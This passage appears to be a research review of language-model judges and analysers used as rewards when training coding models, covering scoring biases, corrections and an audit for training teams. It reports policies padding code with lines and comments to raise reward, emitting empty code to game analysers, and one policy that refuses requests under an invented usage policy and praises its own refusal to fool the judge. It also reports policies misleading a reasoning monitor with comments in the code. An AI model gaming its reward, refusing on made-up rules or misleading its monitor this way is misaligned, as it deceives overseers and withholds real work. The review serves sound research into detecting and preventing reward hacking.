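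When the judge and the policy share weights, each update also changes the judge, so β doesn't stay fixed. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using the model's own ratings of its answers, from 0 to 9, as the reward. The model was given no rating criteria, and the prompts were mostly questions about the model itself, not coding tasks. All 60 runs started from the same model but produced different personas. One model learned to praise its answer as a complete draft worth full marks, which resembles putting "correct code" at the top of a program. Zhong calls this a toy project, but it suggests that self-scoring can amplify accidental differences as well as entrench existing habits.

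Using different judges for different tasks would weaken the effect of any one judge's stylistic bias, because a style that gets a bonus from one judge may get none from another. But the policy might instead learn to infer what each judge rewards. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, predicts that more diverse training makes this kind of reward-seeking more likely to emerge. The formula above assumes one fixed surface feature, so it doesn't cover a policy that adapts its style to the judge.

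### Position

If a coin flip decides which program the judge sees first, position bias adds noise to the scores but doesn't push the policy towards longer code, more comments or any other style. The policy also can't learn to prefer one slot, because it doesn't choose its slot. Let z be +1 when the policy's program y comes first and −1 when it comes second, and let c be the judge's preference for the first slot. Position bias then adds the term c E[z ∇ log π(y)] to the gradient. With random order, this term is zero because z is independent of y.

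Noise in the judge's scores is worst for pairs of programs that are close in quality, so training needs more comparisons before the policy learns to prefer a slightly better program to a good one.

If a judge favours the program it sees first, the effect of a fixed order on training depends on which programs are compared. If every program in a group is shown first against the same reference solution, they all receive the same advantage, which largely cancels out when their scores are compared with each other. But if a developer builds preference pairs for DPO and always puts the new model's program first and an older model's second, the judge will label too many of the new model's programs as winners. The policy will then learn the features that distinguish those programs, including any extra length or comments.

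## What training against automated scorers has done to code

Developers have trained coding models against several kinds of automated scorer, but few published runs isolate the effect of a language-model judge's preferences in code. The clearest case of a coding model padding its programs is from 2024, and it involved a trained reward model as the scorer.

### Extra lines, then extra comments

A policy learns little from tests when all its programs fail them. Dai and colleagues, whose weighting of test and line rewards came up earlier, tried to fix this with a reward model that scores each line of a program. To make its training data, they cut programs off after a given line, had the policy write up to 20 completions, and ran the tests. If any completion passed, they labelled the line +1; otherwise, they labelled it −1. The lines of a failing program are therefore labelled +1 before the error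 and −1 from the error onwards.

Dai and colleagues then trained two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and ByteDance's in-house Doubao-Lite, on a set that included about 30,000 coding problems. The policy received the reward model's prediction at the end of each line, in addition to the test result. The policies first exploited this by writing more lines. For example, a failing program with 20 good lines and 4 bad ones would earn 4 points, because line scores have a weight of 0.25 when a program fails. A passing program with ten good lines would earn only 1.25 points, 1 from the tests and 0.25 from its lines, which have a weight of 0.025 when a program passes. They stopped this by dividing each line's score by the number of lines.

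The next exploit was adding comments. A comment can't break a program, so it also gets +1 whenever the code above it can still lead to a correct program, and it is easier to write than a correct line of code. Dividing the total score by the number of lines doesn't help, because each comment above the error raises the share of lines that get +1. Dai and colleagues therefore gave comments a neutral label of 0. The table shows the average line score, before weighting, of two invented ten-line programs that fail.

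| Failing program | No comments | Ten comments at the top, each scored +1 | Ten comments at the top, each scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on line 7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Error on line 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

According to Dai and colleagues, the neutral label removes the incentive to write needless comments, but the second row suggests that some of that incentive remains. The comments no longer receive any reward themselves, but they still count as lines, so they halve the penalty for the bad code. Dividing by the number of code lines, excluding comments, would fix this.

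The reward model scored comments correctly, since a comment leaves the program as fixable as before. The problem came from adding or averaging scores over lines. A judge that gives the whole program one score doesn't create that particular loophole. But the runs confirm that a policy can learn to vary its length and comments when doing so raises the reward, even when the reward includes test results and the objective includes a KL penalty. With both fixes in place, the line scores raised the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved from 27.5% to 28.5% for Qwen and from 28.2% to 28.9% for Doubao-Lite.

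### Judges as the reward for code

The most direct training run with a language-model judge used CodeUltraFeedback, the dataset of judge scores for coding preferences. Kadam reports that training on it brought CodeLlama-7B-Instruct to a judge score of 7.08, close to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 7.18. Correctness improved too, with the pass rate rising from 37.9% to 43.1%. But GPT-3.5 both labelled the training data and gave the judge scores, so any bias in its scoring that the model learned would count as an improvement. The gains were smaller when GPT-4 Turbo did the scoring.

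The best-known claim about length comes from *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reports that policies trained on a GPT-5 judge wrote outputs 30% longer than those trained partly on rules. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with GRPO on a mixture of mathematics, code, translation and chat. In one condition, GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 10. In another, the researchers wrote a reward for each kind of task, such as running the tests for code. In the third, called RLAR, an agent chose or wrote the reward for each prompt.

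| Policy | Reward | Average output length | LeetCode problems solved | MBPP problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None (before training) | 153 | 11.2% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5 judge | 203 | 7.2% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork Critic | 107 | 10.3% | 45.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chosen by the researchers | 77 | 10.3% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RLAR | 142 | 11.7% | 43.2% |
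| Qwen3 8B | None (before training) | 1,064 | 6.3% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | GPT-5 judge | 1,462 | 21.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Skywork Critic | 692 | 13.0% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | Chosen by the researchers | 693 | 8.5% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | RLAR | 986 | 23.3% | 19.3% |

The 30% figure is low for the comparison it describes. The GPT-5 policies wrote 43% and 48% more than the RLAR policies, and more than twice as much as the policies trained on the researchers' own rewards. The figure is closer to the GPT-5 policies' increases over the untrained models, which were 33% and 37%.

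We can't tell how much of the extra length was code, if any. The averages pool all the benchmarks, and code made up only about 23% of the training prompts and 29% of the test questions. Qwen3 also writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its average probably includes that reasoning.

Feng and colleagues' own results count against their conclusion that a bias toward verbosity is inherent in language models used as rewards. Skywork Critic is also a language model that explains its verdicts, and training on it shortened outputs by 30% for Llama and 35% for Qwen. Training on different judges evidently changed length in different directions, as one would expect from their disagreements about padded code.

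Even GPT-5's effect on length may not come from a bias toward longer answers. The prompt told the judge to compare each answer with a reference, and GPT-5 itself wrote the reference where a dataset had no human-written reasoning. If those references were long, a policy could raise its score by covering the same material, and its answers would grow even if the judge had no length bias.

The GPT-5 judge did well at improving correctness for a scorer that ran no code. Training against it more than tripled Qwen's LeetCode score, a larger gain than the researchers' own reward produced using test results. Llama's LeetCode score fell from 11.2% to 7.2%, a loss of only 9 problems out of 223, but its MBPP score rose.

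Other runs from 2026 use judges on code but reward something other than readability. *PrismaCoder* (2026) trains models to write code that renders visuals. A judge scores each program and its rendered result against a rubric, and a program that doesn't run gets 0. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) uses a judge for web pages written with React, a JavaScript library. The judge rates syntax, imports and the look of the page. Output that isn't React gets a special score, so that the policy can't avoid the task by writing plain HTML. The judge also lists individual lines with a number of points to deduct for each. If lines can only lose points, harmless extra lines earn nothing, which is an improvement on the 2024 rewards. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) fine-tunes software agents with a rubric for how the agent works. A quarter of the weight goes to whether its steps make progress and another quarter to its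 strategy.

*Themis* (2026) trains reward models for code with a separate criterion for readability and maintainability. Kadam, whose review includes 124 studies of training methods, found no well-documented study that used such a model as the reward and then evaluated the result with independent measures. Kadam also found no code study that controls for length when a judge's maintainability score is the reward. Without such studies, we can't tell whether a rise in a policy's readability score during training means that the code has become more readable or only that it has become longer or more heavily commented.

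### Judges as rewards outside code

The fullest test of judges as rewards covers general instructions. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated the scores of a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores from 0 to 9, used those models as judges to train three policies, and then had gpt-oss-120b grade the results. Those grades show whether a policy has improved or has only learned to get high scores from its own judge.

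When the judges scored without reasoning first, most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9, while the policies' grades from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it either. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each prompt raised its agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 87.82 to 89.72, where 100 is perfect agreement, but the policy still ended up exploiting the judge.

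Policies trained against judges that reasoned before scoring kept earning higher grades from gpt-oss-120b, but when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the Llama 3.1 8B policy had learned to trick the judge. It refused the request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, marked the end of its response, and added a note praising the refusal as correct. This also fooled GPT-4.1, which judged a separate benchmark and preferred the policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues had already warned the judge about such tricks in its prompt, and adding warnings about this specific one did not stop it from working.

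A judge's accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide to its safety as a reward. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.82 against 85.94), but only the smaller judge produced policies whose grades stayed high. A coding judge's score on a benchmark such as CodeJudgeBench is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave when used as a reward in training.

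With reasoning judges, grades rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then jumped, apparently when the policies found the trick. Feng and colleagues trained for 80 steps. The runs aren't comparable step for step, but a short run on code that shows only longer answers can't rule out stranger behavior later in training.

The refusals would not carry over to a task with tests, because a refusal would fail them. The self-praise might carry over as a comment similar to "correct code", and here a policy learned it although it wasn't in the prompt. Kadam mentions a more closely related case called CATCH, in which a language model monitored a coding policy's reasoning and became less effective as the policy learned to mislead it with comments in the code. This supports the worry that claims in comments can mislead a judge, but it isn't evidence that training makes policies write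 more of them.

### Rewards from static analysers

A static analyser examines code without running it and reports faults such as security holes, type errors or duplicated logic. Models trained against one have tended to write shorter code, and sometimes no code at all.

The best-known example is REAL, the method in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025). It combines test results with checks for vulnerabilities and type errors. According to Kadam, REAL includes tests because a reward for quality alone led the model to produce empty code or only comments. PurpCode, which trains models to write secure code, had the same problem, because a response with no program in it has no vulnerabilities. Skopin and Kotelnikov found that penalties from an analyser alone pushed small models towards shorter completions.

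An analyser typically counts faults, so the reward is highest when it finds none. If a model makes one reportable fault in every 50 lines, it can improve its score by making fewer faults per line or by writing fewer lines, and the second is easier. Kadam cites a case where effectively empty output got a perfect score on the Maintainability Index, a standard formula for how easy code is to maintain. In the terms used earlier, brevity is the surface feature with the bonus, and without a test result the policy loses no reward for leaving out functionality.

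Runs that also reward working code have mostly avoided this collapse. In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025), models trained with an analyser's quality score wrote code about as correct as that of models trained without it. Human raters who didn't know which model wrote which code preferred the quality-trained Qwen 2.5 3B's in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. They were asked only to pick the higher-quality snippet, so the result could reflect a preference for tidy-looking code, which the analyser also rewards. Still, their ratings weren't used as the reward, so they are better evidence of real improvement than a rise in the score the model was trained on.

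In his own, less encouraging experiment, Kadam trained two versions of Gemma 4 with GRPO to write code that passes its tests and has no analyser findings. He compared them with the original models, taking the best of four samples each time. On the readability and maintainability tasks, the analyser's count of issues per thousand lines fell by about a third, from 19.23 to 12.93 for the 31-billion-parameter model and from 20.65 to 13.96 for the smaller one. But the average score from a judge designed to control for length rose only slightly, from 4.48 to 4.51 and from 4.27 to 4.44 on a five-point scale.

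The models in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), which were rewarded for speed, also learned to drop class wrappers and unused interface structure, which slow a program slightly. A benchmark's testing software needed some of that structure, but the training tasks accepted programs without it, so the models lost no reward by removing it. A judge that gives higher scores to documented, well-structured code would have had the opposite effect. Whether that counts as a bias or a correction depends on who has to use the code afterwards.

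### How verbose agents' code is

Finished models write more redundant code than people do. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that 15 models had extended over several rounds with 473 open-source Python repositories. The models' code had an average verbosity of 0.44 and the repositories' code 0.19, which gives the often-quoted ratio of 2.3.

Verbosity here doesn't mean length. It is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate code elsewhere in the program:

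verbosity = (flagged or duplicated lines) / (all lines of code)

A long program with no repetition would score 0, and adding comments wouldn't directly raise the score. The ratio therefore doesn't mean agents write 2.3 times as much code as people for the same job. Much of the growth comes from copying. Over a project, duplication rose by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns rose by 0.3%.

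The comparison isn't quite even, since the repositories are real projects of many sizes, while the agents wrote new programs to a benchmark's specifications. But popularity doesn't explain the gap, since repositories with fewer than 100 GitHub stars averaged 0.21 and those with more than 10,000 averaged 0.19. Only 18 of the 473 repositories exceeded the agents' average.

Newer models don't consistently write better or worse code. Verbosity rose from 0.43 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.48 for Opus 4.7, but fell from 0.50 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.32 for GPT-5.5. Values vary widely between projects, so the rise for Claude may mean little. Kadam found that maintainability improved with capability across thirteen models, many of them newer than these. But Kadam also cites an audit in which more capable models wrote more bloated code.

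### Rival causes of the verbosity

SlopCodeBench measures finished models, so it can't show which stage of training made them verbose. Judges that reward padding are one possible cause, and there are at least three others.

One possible cause is people's own preferences. Before judges became common rewards, developers trained chat models on human choices between answers, and reward models learned from those choices to favour length. Kadam quotes a finding by Singhal and colleagues that a reward based purely on length reproduced most of the improvement from such training. The finding concerns chat, and it could account for long explanations around code more easily than for duplicated functions. The software developers in the study by Mittal and colleagues preferred shorter explanations than the judges did, so preferences collected from programmers at work might not have the same effect.

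GRPO could also lengthen outputs, because it penalizes long failures less per token. The runs by Feng and colleagues offer a rough check, since all of them used GRPO and differed mainly in the reward. With the rewards the researchers chose, outputs shrank by half for Llama and by a third for Qwen, so the choice of reward mattered more than any effect of GRPO itself. These are lengths of whole answers over about 80 steps, so GRPO could still have a slow effect on code in a much longer run.

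Another possible cause is the text that models learn from. Models don't simply imitate repositories like the 473 in the sample, since their verbosity would then be near 0.19, and it isn't. The repositories themselves hardly changed after January 2024, when AI-written code was becoming common (the median shift was 0.002). But models also train on tutorials, contest solutions and code written by other models, which the sample doesn't represent. Two studies provide direct evidence that the choice of text matters. Kadam cites work by Xue and colleagues, who fine-tuned two models on refactored code and found about 80% fewer code smells, which are signs of poor design, in the models' output. Kuang and colleagues found that cleaning or refactoring the training data made generated code more maintainable, while adding synthetic data made it less so. Of the three causes, this is the only one that researchers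 have tested by changing it and then measuring the code, though neither study measured verbosity as SlopCodeBench defines it.

Training may not fully determine how verbose the code is. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of wasteful habits, its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21, close to the human average. Its program also passed every test in fewer rounds, 9.2% instead of 14.8%, although GPT-5.3 Codex became less verbose with no such loss. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) instead gave agents feedback on the complexity of their code while they worked. This kept erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions, at or below 0.022 throughout SlopCodeBench. Orlanski and colleagues had measured an average of 0.68 without such feedback, though with different models. The agents could evidently write simpler code, but usually didn't unless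 the task called for it.

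## Corrections and what each one costs

A developer can correct a biased judge by changing its prompt, adjusting its scores, adding tests to the reward or retraining it. Swapping the order of two programs, deleting comments and giving comments a neutral label each deal with one problem. The corrections below deal with more, but most also remove information that a good judge would use.

### Writing test cases first

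Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases for each Python program before judging it. Working through concrete inputs should make the verdict depend on what the code does rather than how it looks. The table shows how much each cue changed the judge's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Cue | Correct code, standard prompt | Correct code, test-case prompt | Incorrect code, standard prompt | Incorrect code, test-case prompt |
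|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct code" | +8.4 | +8.1 | −11.7 | −6.7 |
| Expert author | +1.7 | +3.6 | −3.3 | −1.0 |
| Beginner author | −3.7 | −0.6 | +4.3 | −0.7 |
| Wrong description | −10.8 | −3.3 | +13.0 | +3.4 |
| Random variable names | +4.7 | +5.7 | −11.7 | −7.4 |
| Unused function | +1.9 | +4.0 | −6.7 | −5.2 |
| Average size of change | 5.2 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 4.1 |

On correct code, the improvement comes from reducing the effects of wrong descriptions and beginner comments, the two cues that make the judge stricter. Without wrong descriptions, the average change would have risen slightly, from 4.1 to 4.4 points. A worked example can contradict a false description of the program, but it barely reduced how much the words "correct code" raised acceptance of correct programs.

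The correction also lowered accuracy on programs without any cue, from 71.6% to 66.8%. Gemini's acceptance rate for correct programs fell from 79.7% to 63.8%, while its rejection rate for incorrect ones rose only from 63.5% to 69.7%. Its d′ fell from 1.18 to 0.87, so it probably became worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones as well as stricter, though with 200 programs of each kind the drop could be due to chance. If a judge gets the expected output wrong or makes a mistake while tracing the code, it will report a bug in a correct program.

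Running the tests would remove the tracing errors but not the errors in the tests themselves. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes an attempt to close loopholes in existing test suites by adding tests written by a language model. Of 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected a patch known to be correct. That is probably a high estimate of the usual defect rate, because blocking a specific cheat is harder than writing an ordinary test. A judge couldn't replace the check against the known patch. Execution could settle 61 of the judge's verdicts that a new test would block a cheat, and it confirmed only 31 of them.

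### Reasoning before the verdict

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared small Qwen3 judges with their built-in reasoning on and off. They had another model make the worse of two answers more verbose, then measured how consistent the judge's verdicts were. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 83.5% for consistency with reasoning on and 73.9% with it off. When they swapped the order of the answers, the figures were 91.3% and 83.4%. This is evidence about judges in general, because the questions came from a broad benchmark and the study has no separate results for code.

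Higher consistency may come from higher accuracy rather than a smaller bias toward longer answers. On the benchmark's reasoning questions, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 96.1%, and a more accurate judge tends to change its choice less often even if its bias stays the same.

The main drawback of reasoning is that it uses more compute, about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much for the 4-billion-parameter model. Showing the judge seven worked examples instead took 7 to 9 times as much compute and usually helped less. Reasoning was also no substitute for clear criteria on safety questions, where a written rubric brought accuracy to 95.3%, compared with 87.7% for reasoning.

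Stronger reasoning models still favor longer answers when they act as judges. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote pairs of general answers so that the worse one was longer. OpenAI's o4-mini then reversed 30.5% of the verdicts it had got right, and DeepSeek-R1 reversed 22.5%. Kimi K2, which doesn't reason at length before answering, reversed only 13.0%. In the training runs by Liu and colleagues, reasoning judges also rewarded a policy for praising its own refusals.

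### Subtracting the effect of length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected a chat leaderboard on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. They fitted a regression to the judge's choices. In simplified notation, the probability that the model's answer wins on instruction x is

P(win) = logistic(θ + φ tanh(Δℓ/σ) + ψγₓ)

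where logistic(a) = 1/(1 + e^−a). The term θ is the general gap between the two models, Δℓ is the difference in length between their answers, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length predicts the choice, and tanh makes very large differences count for little more than large ones. The last term allows for instructions that are harder or easier for the baseline. To get the corrected win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions, which estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

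The adjustment made the leaderboard harder to game. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate had ranged from 22.9% when the model was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to be detailed, and the adjustment narrowed that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

The regression can't separate the effect of an answer's length from the effect of its content. Suppose half the tasks in a coding benchmark have an edge case that takes 20 extra lines to handle. The new model handles it, the baseline doesn't, and a fair judge picks the new model's program 90% of the time. On the other tasks the programs are equally long and equally good, so each wins half the time. The new model's overall win rate is 70%, and its lead over the baseline comes entirely from better code.

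The length difference is 20 lines on half the tasks and zero on the rest, so σ is 10 and tanh(20/10) is 0.96. If we ignore the difficulty term, the regression fits the data exactly with θ = 0 and φ = 2.28, since 2.28 × 0.96 gives the log-odds of a 90% chance. Setting the length term to zero then gives a win rate of 50%, so the correction removes the model's whole advantage even though the judge had no length bias.

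Dubois and colleagues weakly regularize φ, which would weaken this result slightly. They did so to prevent a different kind of abuse, in which a developer truncates the answers a model gets wrong so that the regression attributes the losses to length.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. When they tripled the length of GPT-4's answers by repeating the text, those answers won less than half of their comparisons. They correct for length by comparing each answer with a reference of similar length. For code, this would still hide part of the merit of a program that does more, because a reference of similar length may handle the same edge cases.

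Estimating φ for code from pairs of programs that differ only in padding would be safer, because the estimate would then include no credit for useful lines. It would apply only to that kind of padding.

A flat penalty on length has the same weakness in training, where the policy would earn a bonus for leaving out an edge case. *Ockhamareto* (2026), a method for training models to write unit tests, gives a brevity bonus to a test suite only if no other suite in its group has a better combination of quality and size. A long suite can still qualify if it catches more faults than any other.

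### Tests before style

An execution gate gives a program no reward unless it passes its tests, and only then adds the judge's score for style. Without a gate, style can make up for failed tests. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, for instance, adds separate scores for format, correctness and quality. If correctness and quality had equal weight, a program that passed 60% of its tests and scored 1 for quality would beat one that passed all of them and scored 0.5, whereas a gate would give the first program no reward.

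A gate does not affect the ranking among programs that pass it, so surface features can still decide that ranking, and they do so more often as the policy improves.

A score gated by tests can also lower correctness. *PreciseCoder* (2026) trains models to fix bugs without rewriting code that already works. With tests as the only reward, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model passed 55.1% of tasks and edited 13.8 lines per task. A second reward multiplied the test result by precision, the share of edited lines that needed to change. This cut edits to 3.3 lines per task but lowered the pass rate to 52.6%. With a third reward, which also gave credit for covering the lines that needed to change, the model passed 55.3% of tasks and edited 3.0 lines per task. Precision was calculated, not scored by a judge, so the drop in the pass rate can't be attributed to judge bias.

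A gate also depends on the quality of its tests. Kadam had models revise their code in response to an analyser and required the code to keep passing the public tests. The share of HumanEval+ problems solved still fell by up to 9.94 points on hidden tests. Kadam found no such loss on contest problems newer than the models, and suspects that HumanEval+ had leaked into the models' training data. If the tests are flawed, a gate can also give wrong rewards. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) includes a scheme for flagging tasks whose tests are stricter or more lenient than the task description.

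Even with perfect tests, a gate gives every failing program the same score, however close it is to correct, so the policy learns nothing from a group in which every program fails.

Developers can also have a judge assess style without rewarding it. In the test-writing tasks of *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the agent's tests must pass on working code and fail on deliberately broken code. A judge then checks the tests against a rubric, but only the items on whether they cover the required cases count towards the result. The items on placement and coding conventions serve as feedback. If this scheme were used as a training reward, the judge's style biases would not affect the updates, but the judge would also put no pressure on the model to write more readable code.

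### Scope items

A rubric can instead penalize needless additions. Under the rubrics Faros AI tested, adding logging and error handling to failed patches lowered their scores, mostly because the patches lost points on the items about scope.

Developers already use such items in training. *Orchard* (2026), an open framework for training agents, includes one on whether the patch is minimal, fixes the root cause and stays within files the agent has read. That item has a weight of 0.15, so halving its mark from 1 to 0.5 lowers the patch's total by 0.075. The other items cover how well the agent tested its own work. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) uses a model to write items for each issue. These items can name the files or functions that should matter and the kind of change to expect.

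The more specific a rubric item is, the more it depends on a guess about the solution. If the issue describes a wrong total on an invoice, the rubric may name the invoice module when the fault is in a rounding function that several modules share. An agent that repairs the function would then get a lower mark for scope than one that patches the invoice, even though its work is better. A general item avoids this but leaves the judge to decide which changes are needless, and the judge may mark down a useful refactoring or a log message that the team would have wanted.

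### Calibrating style offsets

Faros corrects for style when it compares models with similar scores. It estimates each model's style offset on a small sample of tasks with real test results, then adjusts the model's average score. In held-out tests, this recovered most of the ranking accuracy lost to the offsets. Faros is still enlarging the sample to check the corrected rankings.

A simple version of this method compares the average score of a model's failed patches with that of other models' failed patches. If the averages are 0.80 and 0.72, the estimated offset is 0.08. But some of that 0.08 may be deserved because the model's failed patches are closer to correct, and subtracting all of it would penalize the model for failing by less.

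Small samples also limit the precision. If scores on failed patches have a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two models' offsets is uncertain by about ±0.08 with 50 failed patches per model, which exceeds the 0.07 threshold below which Faros calls a tie. With 200 per model, the uncertainty falls to ±0.04.

Calibration helps leaderboards more than training, where a constant offset usually cancels without it. The policy's style also changes as it learns, so an offset measured at the start would soon be out of date.

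### Judges trained against bias

Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench, which tests judges for 12 biases, from pairs of answers labeled with human preferences. For features such as length, attractive formatting and a confident tone, a model removed the feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one. The main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that the change reverses.

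They then trained judges on examples in which the rejected answer displayed one of these features but contained an error. The table compares the results with those of ordinary training. JudgeBench, in the last column, tests general judging ability on hard questions.

| Judge | Training | Correct verdicts reversed | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
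| Qwen2.5 7B, written verdicts | Ordinary | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, written verdicts | Against bias | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reward model | Ordinary | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reward model | Against bias | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | Ordinary | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | Against bias | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 56.6% |

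Reversals fell by 48% to 70%, but agreement on JudgeBench also fell, by 2.6 to 4.0 points. The loss in agreement may be avoidable, because when Zhou and colleagues added the new examples to the Qwen reward model's training data but kept its usual training objective, the model reversed 14.4% of its correct verdicts and its JudgeBench score rose to 63.1%.

More worryingly, all three retrained judges did better on the altered pairs than on the originals. A judge that ignored the added features should do about equally well on both. These judges may have learned that a long or confident answer is usually the worse one, which would be a new bias in the opposite direction. A code judge with this bias would mark code down for having a useful docstring. The reversal rate can't detect this bias because both the training examples and the test add such features to the worse answer. To check for it, researchers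 would also have to add them to the better answer.

The original pairs came from the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, which is 21.9% code according to its 2025 description. JudgeBiasBench therefore probably contains some code, but Zhou and colleagues give no separate results for it, and their features are features of prose.

Yang, Feng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge in three stages (*FairJudge*, ICML 2026). It learned first to follow rubrics, then to prefer verdicts that ignore order, length and formatting, and finally to give matching results whether it scored answers one at a time or compared them in pairs. Agreement with human preferences on one test set rose from 69.6% to 76.8%, and agreement between the two kinds of scoring from 60.6% to 65.5%.

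Leaving out the second stage, which was aimed at bias, lowered agreement with humans by only 1.1 points. The paper doesn't compare reversal rates for length or order before and after training, so it has stronger evidence that the judge improved than that it became less biased. Programming and STEM questions made up 7.1% of the sampled training data, and none of the results are specific to code.

### An audit for a training team

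Testing a judge before training against it is worthwhile because not every flaw matters equally. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) takes known ways of gaming a judge and shows which of them a policy trained against that judge actually exploits. A team that trains on code could run this audit:

1. Take a few hundred programs with good tests, half of them passing. Make edited copies with extra lines, neutral comments, a claim of correctness, different names or an unused function, and run the tests to confirm that the behaviour hasn't changed. Score every copy, and score the originals twice to measure random variation. Report the change separately for passing and failing programs.
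2. If the judge compares pairs, show each pair in both orders and repeat some pairs in the same order. Reversals beyond the rate for repeats are due to position.
3. Collect patches that pass none of their tests, group them by the model or harness that produced them, and compare the judge's average scores on tasks that every source failed. Faros says that its version took about ten minutes per benchmark. Adding checkpoints of the policy as sources would show whether the judge's scores for failed work rise during training.
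4. During training, count lines, comment lines, docstrings, unused functions, duplicated code and claims of correctness in the policy's programs for a fixed set of tasks. Run a control with tests as the only reward, because code can grow longer without any judge.

The counts are necessary even if the first three steps find nothing. If an edit changes individual scores with a standard deviation of 0.1, a test on 400 programs can detect an average bonus of about 0.01 but not one of 0.001, and GRPO can act on either. The matched edits also test only the features the team thought of.

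The most useful number to track is the correlation between each feature and the judge's score within groups where every program passes the tests. If the tests are good, differences in correctness can't explain that correlation. If a feature's count rises and its correlation with the score is positive, the team can add or remove that feature in the policy's latest programs and score them again. People who don't know which version is which should then read a sample, since the longer programs may have become easier to maintain.
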